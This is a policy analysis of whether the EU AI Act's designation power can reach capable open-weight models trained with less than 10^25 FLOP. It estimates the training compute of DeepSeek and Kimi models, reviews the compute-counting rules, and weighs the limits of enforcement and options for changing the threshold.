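As of early December 2026, there is no official record of the Commission designating any model under the AI Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert. An unofficial website claims that the Commission has designated three models, but no Commission announcement supports this.

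Claims about which models the Commission has designated are easy to get wrong. The European Commission's page *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* is about ChatGPT's status as a search engine under a different law, not the models behind it. The Commission also does not normally designate models above the compute threshold.

The Commission does not appear to have published the Article 52(6) list either. The list must include every systemic-risk model, whether or not the Commission designated it, so a lack of designations cannot explain its absence. Providers have had to notify the Commission of such models since August 2025, and the AI Office sent some of these providers questions about Article 55 in August 2026. Trade secrets could justify leaving out some details but hardly the entire list. Without the list, the public cannot reliably confirm that the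 Commission has made no designations, since the Act does not require it to announce them separately.

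## Whether designation can catch capable models trained with less compute

The argument that designation can catch capable low-compute models relies on five premises:

1. Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can come close to the most advanced ones.
2. The Act allows the Commission to designate them.
3. The Commission can notice them in time.
4. It can prove its case.
5. Designation still has an effect after a model's release.

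All five have to be true of the same model. The first is easiest to check for open-weight models, because their developers often publish the figures needed to estimate compute.

### Which models fall below the threshold

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, says the model of that name uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

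Both models are now old. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, of which it uses 16 billion for each token it generates. DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

These estimates count only active parameters. The European Commission's guidelines apply the formula with total parameters only to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, a provider can count the operations performed in training. Putting all 552 billion of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's parameters into the formula would give 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, wrongly placing the model far above the threshold.

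A model's active parameter count is enough to calculate how many tokens it would have to process in training to reach 10^25 FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports this count for two models, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page reports it for a third, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports it for the largest model in an open-source family.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Likely position |
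|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion | Below, since it used 45 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 128 trillion | Almost certainly below |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23 billion | 72 trillion | Very probably below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | Close to the threshold or above it |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | Probably above |

If Kimi K3 was trained on as much data as Kimi K2, its pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so Kimi K3 probably exceeded it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is even more likely to exceed the threshold, because it is a version of Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, according to its listing in the software directory TrustList (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Amazon's open-weight model Ergo cannot be placed above or below the threshold without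 its active parameter count and training token count.

### How close they come to the frontier

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs on par with leading closed models on standard agent tests, including tests of command-line work and software engineering. K2-Horizon's largest model beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of banking tasks and one of them on a test of tool use.

The same reports describe clear weaknesses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that require expert knowledge, and K2-Horizon's main gap is in expert-level scientific reasoning. K2-Horizon's report also compares it with GPT-5.6, which is older than GPT-6 Astra.

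Good benchmark results may exaggerate how useful a model is. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, argues that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and that its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. On this view, Kimi K3 was a good model but not a sudden advance. *Kimi K3*, in the AI newsletter Interconnects, rated the model more highly, ranking it third in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

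The gap is larger in hacking ability, one of the main reasons for concern about advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cybersecurity, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of developing attacks on V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24%, and the leading closed models scored much higher than both. In a longer scenario, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the scenario in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven.

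If Kimi K3 used more than 10^25 FLOP and was still this far behind, models with half as much compute were probably also far behind. The first premise therefore has strong support for coding and office work but much weaker support for cyberattacks and expert science.

### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a technique that lets each layer of a network draw selectively on the output of earlier layers. In Moonshot AI's experiments, a model with this technique matched a standard one with 20% less training compute. A reduction of that size would bring a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP down to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

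Several such improvements can add up. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash, before post-training, roughly matches V4-Pro's base version at knowledge, reasoning and coding. It uses 16 billion active parameters, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro.

However, the leading developers can use better algorithms too. If everyone needs half as much compute for a given result, a small developer can match last year's most advanced models with less compute, while a large one can use the compute it saves to build more capable models. Efficiency gains therefore make the fixed threshold outdated, but they don't necessarily bring low-compute models up to the level of the most advanced ones, which is the standard in Article 3(64).

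Distillation helps developers who are behind more than it helps those in the lead. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. The student can then be much better than its own training compute would suggest, though it usually remains weaker than its teacher.

More compute at the time of use also improves performance. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, try several solutions or keep working on a task for hours without adding to its training compute. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, open-source developers have advanced quickly over the past two years in using compute for reinforcement learning, reasoning and long agent tasks, but barely in using it for bigger models and more data.

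Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold of 10^25, could therefore perform like an unimproved model trained with between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The leading models receive similar improvements, so here too the smaller model could still trail them.

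### What counts towards the total

The European Commission's guidelines tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and in particular any that directly contributes to changing its parameters. They then settle some specific cases:

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
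| Earlier training of models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score another model's answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model | No |
| Research that helps only by teaching the developers something | No |

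The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. The compute used to update the model's parameters clearly counts under the general rule. The compute used to generate the attempts should count too, since they resemble private synthetic data and the model could not learn without them.

Reinforcement learning could in theory take DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over the threshold, but only by using another 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If each token takes eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to learn from it, the model would have to generate and learn from about 44 trillion tokens, almost as many as it processed in pre-training. Private synthetic data would reduce that number, but the model is probably still below the threshold.

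When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute. The highest share they knew of was 14%, excluding a small robotics model. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because the rest added so little to the total. That reasoning no longer works for developers who promote more reinforcement learning as the main improvement in a new version of a model.

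The rule on distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The teacher then generates 5 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes about 10^24 FLOP. The company trains a student model with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, because generating the data counts but training the teacher does not. If the data were public, generating it would not count either, and the total would be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

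A developer that gets its data from another company's teacher model may not know how large that model is, so it can only guess how much compute generated the data, and it would have a reason to guess low.

The official compute total excludes research experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use most of their research and development compute for work other than final training runs. Excluding experiments is reasonable, because a failed one does not make the final model more capable. But a company that experiments heavily to find an efficient method can end up with a better model and a lower official total.

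Providers may choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. DeepSeek gives the cheapest low-precision operations a quarter of the weight of standard ones in a chart of its models' running costs, but it could not use that method to reduce its reported training compute.

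### Whether the law covers them

Every model in the table of compute estimates can write text and was almost certainly trained with more than the 10^23 FLOP set out in the guidelines. There is therefore little doubt that these are general-purpose models that the Commission could in principle designate.

It is unclear whether "equivalent" covers a model that matches the leading models at some tasks and trails them at others. DeepSeek could argue against designating V4.1-Flash by pointing to its weaker results in science. The Commission could answer that, in an overall assessment, matching the leading models on long agent tasks matters more than trailing them by a few points on a science exam.

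The second premise is strongest for a model that matches the most capable models at something dangerous. It becomes weaker the further the model falls behind them, and a model that is merely good and was trained with little compute would not qualify on its capabilities.

### Whether the Commission can notice in time

A famous open-weight model is easy to notice, and its compute may be easy to estimate. DeepSeek published the parameter count, token count and test results for V4.1-Flash in one document, so the AI Office could estimate its compute within minutes. However, Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that "open-weight" does not mean "open-source", and that a company can release weights without disclosing the data or how it developed the model.

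Time is a bigger problem, because a provider can release a model's weights within two weeks of launching it. Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the full weights for release by 27 July. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 5 November. The AI Office has two weeks just to decide whether to follow up a qualified alert, and it could not test a model, hear the provider and adopt a designation in less time than that.

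The European Commission expects to know earlier about models near the threshold. Providers should estimate their compute before the main pre-training run starts, and those that expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life. For example, a provider would have to notify the Commission if a later round of reinforcement learning raised the total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25.

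This does not help with a model at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, whose provider has nothing to report. The AI Office could ask about such models in its regular contacts with developers. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical discussions with them since August 2025. A provider that also makes small models could mention a surprisingly capable one in those discussions, but a company that makes only small models may have no such contact.

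The third premise is therefore mostly false if "in time" means before the weights are public. The premise is more plausible for closed models, because their providers can still change or withdraw them months after launch. But closed models are harder to notice, particularly if the provider sells to only a few customers.

### Whether the Commission can prove its case

Open weights make proof easier, because the Commission can download the model and test it without relying on Article 92.

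A provider's own publicity can also help the Commission. DeepSeek claims that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on "the vast majority of benchmarks" and can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. These claims would make it hard for DeepSeek to argue to the Commission that the model is far from the frontier. However, DeepSeek could cite the gaps it admitted in the same document, and point out that nobody has the complete list of real-world tasks needed to calculate the 95% figure.

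The comparison must also be fair. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results do not describe those models as customers receive them. Kimi K3's overall score in the comparison came from a single benchmark and was very uncertain. A designation based on one benchmark and ten attempts at one scenario would be easy to challenge in court.

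A careful study could avoid these mistakes by using several tests, making more attempts and testing every model under the same conditions. The fourth premise is reasonable for an open-weight model with a clear strength, but it is much harder to establish for a closed model whose provider refuses to cooperate, or for any model only slightly behind the best.

### Whether designation works after release

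Once people have downloaded a model's weights, neither its developer nor the Commission can get every copy back. On the day Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already hosting the model on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models (Willison, 2026). Designation would place duties on Moonshot AI but not on companies that only host the model.

Modified copies are another weakness. Under the European Commission's rule for modified models, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, or about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Someone could remove that model's refusals or train it further on attack methods with a tiny fraction of that compute, and have no duties as a provider.

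In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider measuring changes in behaviour instead, by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to the same questions. They mention a model fine-tuned to become highly proficient in knowledge relevant to chemical or biological weapons. A behavioural test could detect such a change even if the fine-tuning took little compute, but they do not set a threshold for the change and acknowledge that no choice would be objective.

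Designation still has some effect on an open-weight model:

- The provider must keep assessing the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect any version it has not released.
- The classification covers later versions from the same pre-training run. If the Commission had designated Kimi K3 in August 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been covered at its launch in October.
- The provider may have some influence over hosts. Kimi K3's licence requires model-hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, which could include safety conditions.

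The second of these effects is the most useful because it applies before the next release, but it does not extend to a new pre-training run. DeepSeek published its report on V4 in June 2026 and its report on V4.1-Flash in September. V4.1-Flash has a new design and its own pre-training, so a designation of V4-Flash would not have carried over to it.

Many likely candidates come from outside the EU. Interconnects observes that Chinese developers have far less compute than US developers, which makes them more likely to produce strong models below the threshold. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the EU market. Article 54 exempts open-source models from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk, so designation can give the Commission a contact it did not have before.

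A representative does not guarantee compliance. A company with no staff or assets in Europe could refuse to pay a fine, or it could close its European service and leave the weights online. The Commission has more influence over a company that wants European customers. The fifth premise is therefore true for closed models and future versions, but only to a small extent for weights that are already public.

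### Changing the rule instead

The Commission could also change the general compute threshold by delegated act. ai-act-law.eu's copy of Article 51 gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that may make this necessary. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes compute cheaper.

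| Possible change | Effect on a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP | It enters the category and its provider must notify | It also covers weak models such as Qwen3-8B, at 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP | None, and the Commission would have to designate many more models | Some leading open-weight models would probably fall below the threshold too |
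| Add benchmarks to Article 51 | It enters the category if it reaches the required score | The benchmarks need frequent updates |
| Update Annex XIII | None until the Commission designates it | The Commission still has to act model by model |

Adding benchmarks would do most to close the gap, because the Commission's narrow reading of the duty to notify would no longer apply. If a specified benchmark score created a presumption of high-impact capabilities, providers of low-compute models that reached it would have to notify the Commission, which would then no longer depend on noticing those models itself.

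There is no public record of the Commission formally proposing or adopting any of these changes by early December 2026. It has discussed the threshold for more than a year. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to brief national governments that September and preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

The choice between designation and a new rule depends partly on whether the Commission values speed or certainty more. A new rule requires a delegated act, which takes months to prepare and get through the Parliament and the Council but then applies to every provider. The Commission can designate a single model without waiting for either institution, but it has to repeat the work for each additional model.

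### The policy dispute

One argument for keeping a flexible route is that compute alone can miss risky models. Heim and Koessler consider compute the best initial filter, but they accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks. Hacker and colleagues warn that a rule based only on compute may miss smaller systems that are deeply integrated into critical infrastructure, while covering large models that few people rely on.

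Designation could also discourage evasion. A developer that planned to stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would gain little if the Commission could designate the model anyway. Heim and Koessler are less worried about deliberate evasion, because a developer that cuts its compute usually gets a weaker model. Their argument is convincing for pre-training with a fixed method, but less so when the developer can make up the difference by distilling a larger model whose training does not count toward the threshold.

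Civil society groups, supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, called on the Commission in the open letter of November 2026 to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk. The letter was about the most advanced models rather than designation below the threshold, but the independent checks on compute claims that the groups demanded would help with both.

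Critics are concerned about the Commission's discretion over which models to designate. Hacker and colleagues cite a warning in earlier research that unclear thresholds and benchmarks could produce "uneven, politically influenced designations". They also cite a constitutional objection that the law's vague concept of systemic risk leaves too much to political judgement. These concerns would be serious if the first designations were all of Chinese models and similar European models were not designated. The Commission could reduce them by publishing its reasons and the tests it used.

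France and Germany sought a higher threshold because of the burden on their own companies. That burden is an even stronger argument against designating models below the threshold, because a company that trains with less compute probably has less money for safety testing and security. Designation would also end an open-source developer's exemption from the documentation duties. Moonshot AI probably could not claim that exemption for Kimi K3 anyway, since it describes the model as open-weight, not open-source, and restricts some commercial use.

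If the Commission designated only models with strong evidence of systemic risk, few companies would bear the burden of designation. The uncertainty would affect more companies, because every developer of a capable low-compute model would have to consider whether the Commission might designate its model too.

The most practical objection is that case-by-case designation is slow. By Stan's figure, the evaluation unit has 36 people, which leaves little capacity for building a case against a small model while also supervising the largest ones. In the invented example of the coding agent, the Commission took about eight months from the first report to the decision. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek each released a stronger successor in about three months. At that pace, designation is most useful for a model that stays in use for years or shares its pre-training with later versions.
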